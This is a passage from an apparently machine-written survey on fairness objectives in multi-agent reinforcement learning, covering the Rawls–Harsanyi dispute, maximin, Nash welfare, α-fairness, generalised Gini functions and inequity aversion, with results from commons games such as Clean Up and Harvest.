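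5. Their choice is final. They have little basis for estimating probabilities, they can live with the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and they could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Under these conditions it is rational to choose by the worst outcome.
6. A society that maximises total or average utility might sacrifice some people's liberties or livelihoods. Rawls's principles rule this out, so the parties choose them.

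Rawls gives first priority to equal basic liberties, then to fair equality of opportunity, and then to the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. A designer who maximises the lowest return applies only the difference principle and leaves out the two principles that Rawls ranked above it.

The argument is also weakest as a defence of that principle. A society could guarantee liberties, opportunities and a decent minimum income, and beyond that maximise average utility. Its worst outcome would be tolerable, so premise 5 would no longer apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later accepted this and relied mainly on reciprocity instead. Unlike a fixed minimum, the difference principle never lets the better-off gain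 at the expense of the worse-off.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment before Rawls and reached a utilitarian conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) asks the reader to choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash. The maximin rule therefore requires staying in New York, however small the risk and however good the job, and for the same reason it forbids ever crossing a street.

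He proposes that the parties behind the veil should assume an equal chance of ending up as any of the n members of society. Their expected utility is then

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_n)/n

which is average utility. With a fixed number of agents, this ranks outcomes exactly as the utilitarian sum does. Choosing by the worst outcome, Harsanyi argues, amounts to being almost certain that one will be the worst-off person, and he sees no rational ground for that.

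Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. In one of his own examples, one gamble pays 0 or n and another pays 1/n or 1. With n = 100, maximin picks the gamble that pays 0.01 or 1 over the one that pays 0 or 100, which is absurd unless the chooser needs 0.01 to stay alive. His defenders say that the choice behind the veil of ignorance is like that life-or-death case, because nobody can renegotiate it. People who buy insurance against calamity are not irrational either. Harsanyi replies that where maximin leads to sensible choices, maximising expected utility leads to nearly the same ones.

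Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals and not about a technical question in decision theory. That seems right, because anyone who averages over all positions has already accepted that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which is the point in dispute.

Rawls's argument gives only limited support to maximin as a training reward, because agents in a grid game play thousands of episodes and a bad division in one can be corrected in the next. The argument is stronger where a loss is permanent. Harsanyi himself accepted that maximin could be a useful approximation in practical work such as setting taxes, because it requires less detailed comparison of how much different people gain.

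### A tiny gain at a great cost

Harsanyi's most troubling cases are those in which the worst-off person can gain only a little. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, as Harsanyi reads it, the doctor should treat the cancer patient.

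Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for institutions and not for a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi called this defence inept because a whole health service also has to choose between favouring the patients who would benefit most and the most hopelessly ill. Rawls could have given a better reply by pointing out that he meant the difference principle for people who take a full part in economic cooperation, and left care for serious disability to other principles. This removes some of the counterexamples, but the difference principle then leaves out some of the worst-off people.

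The problem arises in the model pool if the fifth agent is so clumsy that it uses up 46 units of the stock for every unit it keeps. If it takes nothing, the other four can have 12.5 units each. Maximin instead gives every agent 1 unit, with the fifth using 46 units of the stock to get its one and the others sharing the remaining 4. The fifth agent gains 1 unit and the others lose 46 in total. Leximin gives the same allocation.

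Someone can think that the fifth agent should get something and still find this excessive, because maximin gives the worst-off agent absolute priority. The next section describes a wider family of welfare functions that also allow weaker priority, with maximin as the limiting case.

### When an equal split saves nobody

Now suppose all five agents harvest normally but each needs 12 units a round to survive. The pool yields 50 a round, so an equal split gives each agent 10 and all five die. If four agents take 12 each and the fifth takes the remaining 2, those four survive indefinitely. Letting everyone take 12 only delays the problem, because the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40 and cannot feed all five in the third round. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against equal division with a similar case, in which ten people each need five units and there are forty units to share.

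The verdict of maximin depends on what the designer counts.

| What the designer counts for each agent | Lowest value, equal split | Lowest value, four take 12 | Maximin prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units harvested | 10 | 2 | Equal split |
| Survival (1 or 0) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Chance of survival, with lots drawn for who goes short | 0 | 0.8 | Drawing lots |

If the return is measured in harvested units, maximin selects the equal split, under which every agent dies. Summing harvests over a lifetime does not change this, because each agent under the equal split gets 10 before it dies, while the excluded agent gets only 2. If the designer counts survival instead, maximin ranks one death and five deaths equally, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of saving four agents.

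The lottery matters because researchers often define maximin on expected returns, as *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. If chance decides which agent starves, every agent has the same expected return before the draw. At γ = 0.8, this is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 2 = 48.4 units, far better than 10, even though one agent still starves after the draw.

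When agents play many episodes, the designer must also choose whether to find the lowest return in each episode or the lowest total across episodes. Suppose two agents take turns at an unrewarded job, so that in each episode one earns 0 and the other 10. After two episodes each has 10, so the lowest total is 10, but the lowest return in each episode is 0, so the sum of these minima is 0. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats these as separate objectives and notes that the sum of the minima never exceeds the minimum of the totals.

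Rawls's argument gives no reason to choose the equal split here. Premise 5 requires a guaranteed minimum that people can live with, and nobody in this example can live on 10 units. (A later section looks at what language-model agents do under fatal scarcity.)

### Why the lowest return is hard to learn from

*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a direct way to train on maximin. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, adds up each agent's rewards, and finds the agent with the lowest sum. It then changes the policy to make actions associated with high returns for that agent more likely. This update does not use the other agents' returns, whereas an update under proportional fairness uses every agent's return.

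Besides wasting data, this makes the target unstable. Suppose two agents have returns of 9 and 10. An update that helps the first changes their returns to 11 and 8, so the next update has to help the second and may undo the change. When two agents have nearly equal returns, chance variation in the batch can determine which one the algorithm treats as worst off.

The objective has a kink wherever a different agent becomes the worst-off, so ordinary gradient methods do not quite apply. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a method that handles kinks, but its error is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K steps. Cutting the error to a tenth may therefore take a hundred times as many steps.

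One remedy, from *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, is to treat the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner maximises a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, and the adversary chooses the weights to minimise it, which moves weight towards agents that are doing badly. If the weights change gradually, several agents' returns can influence training.

At the start of Clean Up nobody has any apples, and the lowest return stays at zero until every agent has eaten one. Until then, an agent that discovers cleaning and so feeds two others would get no reward for it. Agents that learn separately also need a way to find out who is worst off. *Distributed Online Planning for Min-Max Problems in Networked Markov Games* (2024) deals with agents that can exchange information only with their neighbours, and reports that few earlier studies had agents jointly maximise the worst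 performer's return.

### RAWL-E: four agents and a supply of berries

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) tested a simpler approach, RAWL-E, in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*. Each agent keeps its own reward and adds a bonus or penalty that depends on the lowest well-being in the group. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it can survive on its health and the berries it carries, and every agent can see the others' well-being.

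Four agents forage on a grid that starts with 12 berries. They can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. An agent loses health at every step, gains health by eating, and dies if its health reaches zero. An episode ends after 50 steps or when all four agents are dead. The agents learn with DQN. A separate module records habits that at least 90 per cent of them share, which the researchers count as norms.

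In the first scenario, capabilities harvest, some berries are on the ground, where only short agents can find them, and others are in trees, where only tall agents can. In the second, allotment harvest, each agent can pick only in its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. Throwing berries is therefore the way to help an agent that cannot reach enough food.

A RAWL-E agent gives itself +0.4 when the lowest well-being rises. The paper describes the −0.4 penalty in two ways. The formal definition applies it when the lowest well-being falls. The description of the experiment applies it when the agent could have raised the lowest well-being but chose another action. The difference matters because health falls at every step, so the first version would often punish an agent that could not have prevented the fall.

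The baseline agents also received 0.5 for throwing a berry, so they were not purely selfish. They got 1.0 for finding or eating a berry, while RAWL-E agents got 0.8 to offset the extra reward from the bonus. The results are averages over 2,000 test episodes.

| | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL-E | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
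| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Gini coefficient, well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gini coefficient, berries eaten | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The agent with the lowest well-being did better by about a third in the first scenario and half in the second, and inequality fell in both. RAWL-E agents threw berries more often, and under broader conditions, than the baseline agents. Total well-being rose significantly in the allotments. But the differences in berries eaten, in total and by the agent that ate least, were not statistically significant, and Woodgate and colleagues class the gain in survival as negligible.

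Lowering the reward for eating from 1.0 to 0.8 also made throwing relatively more attractive, so the bonus may not explain all of the extra generosity. No group trained on the total of all returns, so it is unclear whether focusing on the worst-off agent worked better than a common reward would have. Under the printed settings, an agent starts with enough health for 500 steps, so none could starve within 50. At least one of those settings is presumably a misprint.

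The main limitation for studying a shared resource is that agents cannot overharvest, because every eaten berry regrows at a random place on the grid. Eating a berry sooner brings the next one sooner, the reverse of what happens in Commons Harvest. The researchers use "more sustainable society" to mean one where the agents' total well-being is higher and they live longer.

### Maximin where the stock can collapse

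No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained agents on maximin in an environment where the stock can collapse. RAWL-E's results should not be applied to such a setting, because its bonus depends only on whether the minimum rises or falls, not by how much.

Suppose the model pool's agents got +0.4 whenever the lowest harvest rose from one round to the next and −0.4 whenever it fell. Starting from 10 each, they could take 11 in the first round and 12 in each of the next two, which empties the pool. They would collect the bonus twice and pay the penalty once, when the harvest drops to zero. Holding steady at 10 would earn no bonus at all. The agents' own harvest rewards might still restrain them, if they were patient enough, but the bonus would push the other way. (Rawls handled saving for later generations with a separate principle, a matter for a later section.)

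The closest recent experiments trained agents on other objectives. *Kant-Q* (2026) uses a simulated fishery in which the lake collapses if too few fish remain. Independent learners tried to catch 42 to 48 tons on average from a full lake and destroyed it in the first month. With a team reward, the lake survived all 12 months and the average catch was 113 tons, but the catches were unequal (equality score 0.70). The Kant-Q algorithm learns one action for all agents to take. Each agent caught 120 tons and the lake survived, so the lowest catch was higher than the average under the team reward. This avoids having to track the worst-off agent, but it relies on the agents being interchangeable. If one fisher were less skilled, the same action would no longer give everyone the same return.

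*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports the lowest return of any agent in Commons Harvest and two other games, but does not train on it. Its most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. In Commons Harvest, agents that could see one another's true rewards produced the most, and almost all of the extra went to a single agent.

However, a group can do badly in these games even when its agents are equal. In the Harvest experiments of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), all the training methods tended to produce high equality, including those whose agents had eaten nearly every apple by the end of the episode. The worst-off agent in such a group is poor because every agent is, so moving apples from one agent to another would hardly help it.

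## Welfare functions between the total and the minimum

A designer may want a welfare function between the utilitarian sum, which does not depend on who gets the harvest, and maximin, which depends only on the lowest return. Such a function accepts a smaller total to help a poor agent, but limits how much of the total is given up. Economists and network engineers developed several of these functions long before anyone trained agents on them.

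### Three requirements

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, take their requirements for a welfare function from the literature on fair division. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use much the same requirements.

Efficiency requires the function to rank outcome A above outcome B if every agent gets at least as much in A as in B and some agent gets more. (Perolat and colleagues use "efficiency" differently, to mean the total harvest per step.) Symmetry requires that swapping two agents' returns makes no difference, so (30, 5, 5, 5, 5) is exactly as good as (5, 30, 5, 5, 5).

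The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle concerns equality. It requires welfare to rise when some amount moves from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. For example, (25, 10, 5, 5, 5) must rank above (30, 5, 5, 5, 5).

The sum satisfies efficiency and symmetry but not the transfer requirement, because transfers don't change it. Maximin satisfies only symmetry, because its value stays the same after any gain or transfer that leaves the lowest return unchanged. Leximin satisfies all three requirements.

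The requirements still leave a lot open. Suppose the agents in the model pool can end up with either of these harvests per round:

A = (8, 8, 8, 8, 8)

B = (30, 5, 5, 5, 5)

Ten units each would be better than either A or B, since it gives everyone more than A does and can be reached from B by transfers alone. But if only A and B are available, the three requirements don't determine which is better. B has 50 units in total and A has 40, so the designer has to decide whether equality is worth losing 10 units.

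### Nash welfare and α-fairness

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns:

W = (R₁ × R₂ × … × R_N)^(1/N)

Nash welfare comes from John Nash's solution to the problem of how two bargainers should divide a gain. It equals 8 for A and the fifth root of 18,750, or about 7.15, for B, so it ranks A higher even though A has the smaller total.

Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, log R₁ + … + log R_N. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever a return doubles, whether from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100, so percentage changes are what matter, and the rule is also called proportional fairness. An outcome is proportionally fair if the agents' percentage changes would sum to zero or less under any feasible alternative. Starting from 10 units each, a move to B would increase one agent's return by 200 per cent and reduce the other four agents' returns by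 50 per cent each. These changes sum to zero, so the move is not an improvement.

Nash welfare belongs to a family called α-fairness, which Mo and Walrand introduced in 2000 for sharing capacity on computer networks:

W = Σᵢ Rᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) for α ≠ 1, and W = Σᵢ log Rᵢ for α = 1

With α = 0 this is the utilitarian sum, and as α grows it approaches maximin. (The earlier section on the group's total used α for something else, the weight on other agents' rewards, which we call the altruism weight from here on.) With α = 0.5 the formula is twice the sum of the square roots, which gives 28.84 for B and 28.28 for A, so the designer still picks B.

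These scores are hard to interpret because their scale changes with α. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the generalised mean instead:

((R₁^p + … + R_N^p)/N)^(1/p)

With p = 1 − α it ranks outcomes exactly as α-fairness does (at p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean), but the result is in units of return. It gives the equal return that would be just as good as the unequal outcome. For A this is always 8. For B it falls as α rises:

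| α | Equal return as good as B | Most units worth giving up to make B equal | Value of one more unit at 5, relative to one more at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.32 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 7.15 | 14.2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 36 |
| Very large (maximin) | 5 | 25 | no limit |

Moving from B to A costs 10 units. That is too much at α = 0.5 and acceptable at α = 1, and the verdict changes at about 0.62. Choosing α therefore means choosing how much output to pay for equality, and the mathematics doesn't recommend a price. (A later section describes a case where choosing by Nash welfare equalised the agents by lowering output.)

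The clumsy agent from the previous section uses up 46 units of the stock for every unit it keeps, so it gets less as the welfare function gives less priority to the worst-off. Maximin gives all five agents 1 unit each. With α = 2, the clumsy agent keeps 0.68 units and the other four get about 4.6 each. Under Nash welfare, it keeps 0.22 and the others get 10 each.

In that last case every agent receives 10 units of the stock, however clumsy the fifth agent is. This is because multiplying one agent's returns by a constant multiplies the Nash welfare of every outcome by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Fan and colleagues tested this property with an agent that gathers gold, gems and swords, treating each kind of resource as a separate party. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, an agent trained on a weighted sum switched to swords and ignored gems, while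 the agent trained on Nash welfare gathered roughly the same mix as before.

This is convenient for a designer who can't tell whether two agents' rewards are on the same scale. But it also means Nash welfare gives an agent no extra resources to make up for a handicap of this kind.

### Generalised Gini functions

Another family works with ranks. A generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average, with larger weights on the poorer agents:

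W = w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + w_N R₍N₎, where w₁ > w₂ > … > w_N > 0 and the weights add up to 1

This weighted average approaches the average return as the weights become equal, and maximin as all the weight moves to the poorest agent. With five agents and weights of 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25, from poorest to richest, it equals the average return multiplied by the equality measure E from the first section. For B that is 10 × 0.6 = 6.

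The ranking of A and B depends only on w₅, the weight of the richest agent. B scores 5 + 25w₅, so A ranks higher if w₅ is below 0.12. Under equal weights, w₅ is 0.2 and B ranks higher.

Unlike in α-fairness, an agent's weight in this function depends only on its rank, not on how far ahead it is. The function also works for zero and negative returns. Its disadvantage is that the weights jump when two agents swap ranks, so it has kinks, as maximin does. Siddique and colleagues write it as the lowest value over all assignments of the weights to the agents. A learner can therefore treat it as a game against an adversary that assigns the weights, similar to the method for maximin in the previous section.

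### Why welfare does not add up over time

A learner that maximises a sum can treat each step separately, because a reward of 1 adds the same amount whatever happened before. But under the functions above, a reward's value depends on what the agents already have.

Siddique and colleagues give an example with two parties and generalised Gini weights of 0.8 for the lower return and 0.2 for the higher. The parties have so far received 10 and 0, and one action remains. Giving them (0, 10) would bring their total returns to (10, 10), which scores 10. Giving them (5, 5) would bring the totals to (15, 5), which scores 7. The uneven split is therefore fairer, because it corrects the earlier imbalance. If the actions are scored only on the rewards still to come, they get 2 and 5, and the even split seems fairer. An agent that sees only the current state can't correct this mistake, because it doesn't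 know what each party has already received.

Fan and colleagues give an example in which an agent without memory does badly. One of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives 1 to every user but one. If it remembers who already has a reward, it leaves that user out, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right user with probability 1/n, and a wrong guess leaves someone with 0, which makes Nash welfare 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows.

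The remedy is to add each party's running total to the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, then define the reward at each step as the change in welfare:

W(total so far + new rewards) − W(total so far)

These changes add up to the welfare of the whole episode, apart from a constant, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise them. However, the agent has to learn about a larger state, and in one of Fan and colleagues' test environments, learning slowed as the number of parties grew. Both papers train a single agent that serves several parties. If five separate agents harvested a pool, each would need to see everybody's running total.

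### Expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns

When outcomes are random, a policy can be scored by averaging each agent's payoff and then applying the welfare function, or by applying the function to each outcome and then averaging. The order makes no difference for a sum, but it can reverse the ranking of policies under Nash welfare. Suppose one policy tosses a coin to decide which of two agents gets 20 units and which gets nothing, while another always gives them 9 each. The coin toss ranks higher if payoffs are averaged first, since each agent then averages 10 units. If Nash welfare is applied first, the equal split ranks higher, because the coin toss always leaves one agent with nothing and so has a Nash welfare of zero.

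| Policy | Nash welfare of the expected returns | Expected Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (20, 0) and (0, 20) | 10 | 0 |
| Always (9, 9) | 9 | 9 |

Under the coin toss, each agent's expected return is 10, so the Nash welfare of the expected returns is 10. But in every episode one agent gets nothing, which makes Nash welfare 0, so its expected value is also 0. All the functions in this section are concave, so expected welfare never exceeds the welfare of the expected returns.

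*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends expected welfare when the outcome of a single run matters, and the welfare of expected returns when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because the welfare of expected returns can rate a policy as fair even when it is unfair in every episode.

Siddique and colleagues argue for the other order, applying the welfare function to expected returns, on the grounds that expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment when the welfare function is nonlinear. But their construction doesn't quite follow this advice. The step-by-step changes described above add up to the welfare of each episode, so an agent that maximises their average total maximises expected welfare. The two objectives are the same when outcomes involve no chance, but can differ otherwise.

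Expected welfare is also much harder to maximise than the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare (unless P = NP), even in a small environment without randomness. Their proof takes the problem of dividing indivisible goods, which is known to be hard, and rewrites it as an environment where the agent hands out one good at each step, so an efficient way to find nearly optimal policies would also solve the division problem. The welfare of expected returns avoids this difficulty because a policy can randomise, and a half chance of a good counts as half the good. This is also why Siddique, Li and Cao find that random policies can be fairer than deterministic ones. However, an agent that loses the draw still goes without the good, as in the lottery for survival in the previous section.

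### Weighting each agent by 1/V

The logarithm leads to a simple training rule. Let Vⱼ be agent j's expected return from the start of an episode, and let θ be the parameters of the policy. Under the utilitarian sum, the direction of improvement is

∇(V₁ + … + V_N) = ∇V₁ + … + ∇V_N

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to θ. Under proportional fairness the chain rule gives

∇(log V₁ + … + log V_N) = ∇V₁/V₁ + … + ∇V_N/V_N

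The only change is that each agent's term is divided by its expected return. A standard result called the policy gradient theorem expresses each ∇Vⱼ through the advantages Aⱼ, where Aⱼ is how much better agent j can expect to do after a given action than it does on average from the same state. Substituting it, Xu and colleagues obtain

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( Σⱼ Aⱼ/Vⱼ ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where J is the sum of logarithms and π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of the chosen action. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its weighted advantage is positive. Suppose two agents expect 30 and 5, and an action would cost the richer one 5 units and gain the poorer one 1. Under the sum its advantage is −4. Under proportional fairness it is −5/30 + 1/5, or about +0.03, so the action becomes slightly more likely.

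For other values of α, the divisor is Vⱼ^α. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* shows that maximising the product gives the same weights as maximising the logarithm, multiplied by a factor common to all agents. Because the expectation is inside the logarithm, this rule maximises the welfare of expected returns, separately for each starting position.

Fixing larger weights for the agents that tend to do badly may not be enough. Fan and colleagues searched over many sets of fixed weights for a simulated taxi with several routes to serve. None led the taxi to serve every route, because some routes always remained more rewarding than others. The weights 1/V avoid this by shrinking as an agent's return grows.

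### Zero and negative returns

If one agent has nothing, the product of the returns is zero however much the others have, so Nash welfare is the same for (0, 12, 12, 12, 12) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The logarithm of the product is then minus infinity, and the weight 1/V grows without limit as V approaches zero. The product is not a meaningful measure of welfare when returns are negative, since two agents with returns of −2 and −3 would score 6, while two agents with returns of 2 each would score only 4.

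Most implementations therefore add a small constant and maximise Σ log(Rᵢ + ν). An agent's first apple then raises the objective even if other agents have none, unlike under maximin. The constant also caps the weights, so with ν = 0.1 an agent with no return has a weight of 10 rather than infinity.

However, the offset changes the welfare function. A large offset makes the differences between agents matter less and moves the objective towards the sum. With ν = 7, the logarithm ranks B above A. Even with a small offset, rescaling one agent's rewards can change the ranking, which cannot happen without an offset.

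If returns can be negative, the offset has to exceed the largest possible loss. In their simple two-player games, Xu and colleagues subtract the game's lowest payoff from every payoff, which removes negative values but leaves the lowest at zero. For the longer games, they assume that rewards are positive.

### Seven agents in Clean Up

Xu and colleagues combine the logarithm with partial altruism. Agent i maximises

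log Vᵢ + a Σⱼ≠ᵢ log Vⱼ

where a is the altruism weight. At a = 1 every agent has the same objective, Nash welfare.

In theory the logarithm reduces the altruism a group needs. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, with 1 added to every payoff so that the logarithms exist. Cooperators get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while its partner gets 1. If agents add up raw payoffs, mutual cooperation is stable once a is at least 2/3. With logarithms the threshold is

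(log 6 − log 4)/(log 4 − log 1)

or about 0.29. The logarithm shrinks the defector's gain from 4 to 6 and magnifies the partner's fall from 4 to 1.

The researchers then trained seven agents on Clean Up, each with its own neural networks, using a version of the PPO algorithm. With a = 1, the group trained on proportional fairness collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and the seven agents ate similar amounts. The group trained on the sum levelled off near 40 apples. Only two of its agents learned to harvest, and the other five cleaned the river or did nothing. That group's Gini coefficient was near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

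A threefold gain from a fairer objective is surprising, because the sum is already higher for 120 apples than for 40. If agents trained on the sum stopped at 40 when 120 was possible, they failed to maximise their own objective. The gain therefore doesn't show that proportional fairness is a better definition of a high total. Xu and colleagues' explanation is essentially the lazy-agent problem. Dividing by V weakens the signal from agents that already eat a lot, and an imbalance pushes the others to explore.

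Their results for different altruism weights fit this explanation. The group with a = 0.7 collected the most apples, while the group with a = 0.2 cleaned too little. The fully cooperative group had the lowest total and the least equality, although the Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every weight. With a noisier learning algorithm, the best weight was 0.5. Guo and colleagues had also found, on the same implementation of Clean Up, that a half-and-half mix of raw rewards beat the common reward, so part of the benefit comes from keeping some self-interest rather than from the logarithm.

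The setting also made fairness easy to achieve. The researchers limited episodes to 100 steps to study the effect of starting positions. They acknowledge that seven agents did not deplete the apples enough to create real scarcity, and suggest repeating the experiment with more agents and slower regrowth. They also suggest using a stronger algorithm for the group trained on the sum.

### α-fair learning against a stronger baseline

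The same group soon made that comparison in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026). The paper adapts two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, in which agents update their policies one at a time in random order. Each update takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made, so no agent adjusts to policies that others have already replaced.

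In its idealised form, the method never lowers the welfare objective from one round of updates to the next, and it approaches a point where no agent can raise the objective by changing only its own policy. This point may not be the best outcome, because several agents might still raise the objective by changing their policies together. The guarantee also assumes that rewards are positive and bounded and that agents see the whole state, but most agents in these games see only part of it.

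The researchers used α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with an offset of 0.1, on 500-step episodes of Harvest and Clean Up. They compared the results with those of the original algorithms trained on the total and of the proportional-fairness method from their earlier paper.

| | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Apples, compared with training on the total | Slightly more | Almost the same |
| Equality, compared with training on the total | Higher | Higher |
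| Effect of raising α | Fairer, except for HAPPO at 1.5 | Fairer |
| Earlier proportional-fairness method | Level with α-fair HATRPO; more apples but less equality than α-fair HAPPO | Apparently better than the new methods |

So the threefold advantage in Clean Up nearly disappeared once the group trained on the sum had a better algorithm. The gain in equality remained, with no visible drop in apples collected. This result is more modest than the earlier one but more believable.

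The Harvest runs give little evidence about sustainability. Early in training, the agents stripped the map sooner as they became better at harvesting, but later the apples lasted for all 500 steps under every algorithm, including those trained on the total. Most groups also nearly stopped using the beam, so their equality did not depend on taking turns knocking one another out.

Values of α above 1 made training unstable. With an offset of 0.1, an agent that expects no apples gets about 14 times the weight of one that expects 20 at α = 0.5, 201 times at α = 1, and 2,850 times at α = 1.5. The richer agents practically disappear from the objective, so training depends almost entirely on the worst learner. If that agent gets stuck, the updates become erratic. HAPPO's harvest in Clean Up repeatedly collapsed at α = 1.5. For HATRPO at that setting, the researchers limited the size of each policy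 change to a tenth of what they otherwise allowed. A designer who wants strong priority for the poorest agent may therefore find that the learning algorithm can't achieve it.

The effect of generalised Gini functions has also depended on the algorithm. Siddique, Li and colleagues trained a single agent to gather four crops that regrow at different rates, treating each crop as a party. When PPO maximised the total, it earned 700, nearly all from one crop. When it maximised a generalised Gini function, the total fell to 483, but the lowest return from any crop rose from near zero to 52. Two other algorithms trained on the same function left the lowest return near zero. The researchers' own method, which adjusts a trained agent's choices without retraining it, did little better.

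### Equality beyond what Nash welfare would buy

A designer can also use these functions only as metrics. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* reports the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum of the agents' returns, which correspond to α = 0, 1 and infinity. Its training method, FCGrad, computes one update that would raise an agent's own return and another that would raise the group's average. If the two updates conflict, FCGrad takes the one for whichever return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other return.

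With four agents in Clean Up, FCGrad achieved about the same mean reward as training on the total, and a higher geometric mean and minimum. Its Gini coefficient was 0.22, compared with 0.56 for training on the total. In Harvest, FCGrad did better on the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum.

In the paper's coin game, a green and a red agent each get 1 for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Fifteen of every sixteen coins are green. FCGrad made the two agents' returns almost equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.01, while training on the total gave 0.47.

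Whether this is desirable depends on α. Each green coin that the red agent takes gains it 1 and costs the green agent 3. If the agents collect all the coins, the best outcomes per sixteen coins are these:

| Objective | Green coins left to the red agent | Green agent's return | Red agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Nash welfare | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
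| Maximin | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

The maximin solution here gives both agents equal returns. Maximizing Nash welfare leaves the green agent earning three times as much as the red one, because moving closer to equality would lower the green agent's return by a larger percentage than it would raise the red agent's.

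## Penalising inequality between agents

Inequity aversion changes each agent's own reward to what it harvests minus a penalty for the gaps between its earnings and those of the other agents. Inequity-averse agents therefore have different objectives, which can conflict, whereas agents that train on a welfare function, which ranks outcomes for the whole group, all have the same objective.

The standard formula comes from behavioural economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people in laboratory games keep cooperating when they can punish free riders, even though punishing costs them money. They proposed that some people care about equity and value an outcome as

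Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here α is the weight on being behind others (disadvantageous inequity) and β is the weight on being ahead of them (advantageous inequity). This α is unrelated to the α of α-fairness or the altruism weight. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α should be larger than β.

With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best in the 2018 experiments described below, five agents would score these outcomes as follows:

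| Harvests | Score of the first agent | Score of each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| (30, 5, 5, 5, 5) | 28.75 | −26.25 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the rich agent is 25 units ahead of every other agent and loses only 0.05 × 25 = 1.25. Each poor agent is 25 units behind one of its four partners and loses 5/4 × 25 = 31.25, which leaves it at −26.25. It would get 0 if every agent had nothing, so it is worse off here than in that case. The same holds for any α above 0.8.

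The rich agent has little reason to share. If it gives one unit to a poor agent, the gap between those two shrinks by 2 and the gaps to the other three shrink by 1 each. This reduces its inequality penalty by 5β/4, so giving leaves it no worse off only if β is at least 0.8. With β = 0.05, the smaller penalty makes up for about 6 per cent of what it gives away.

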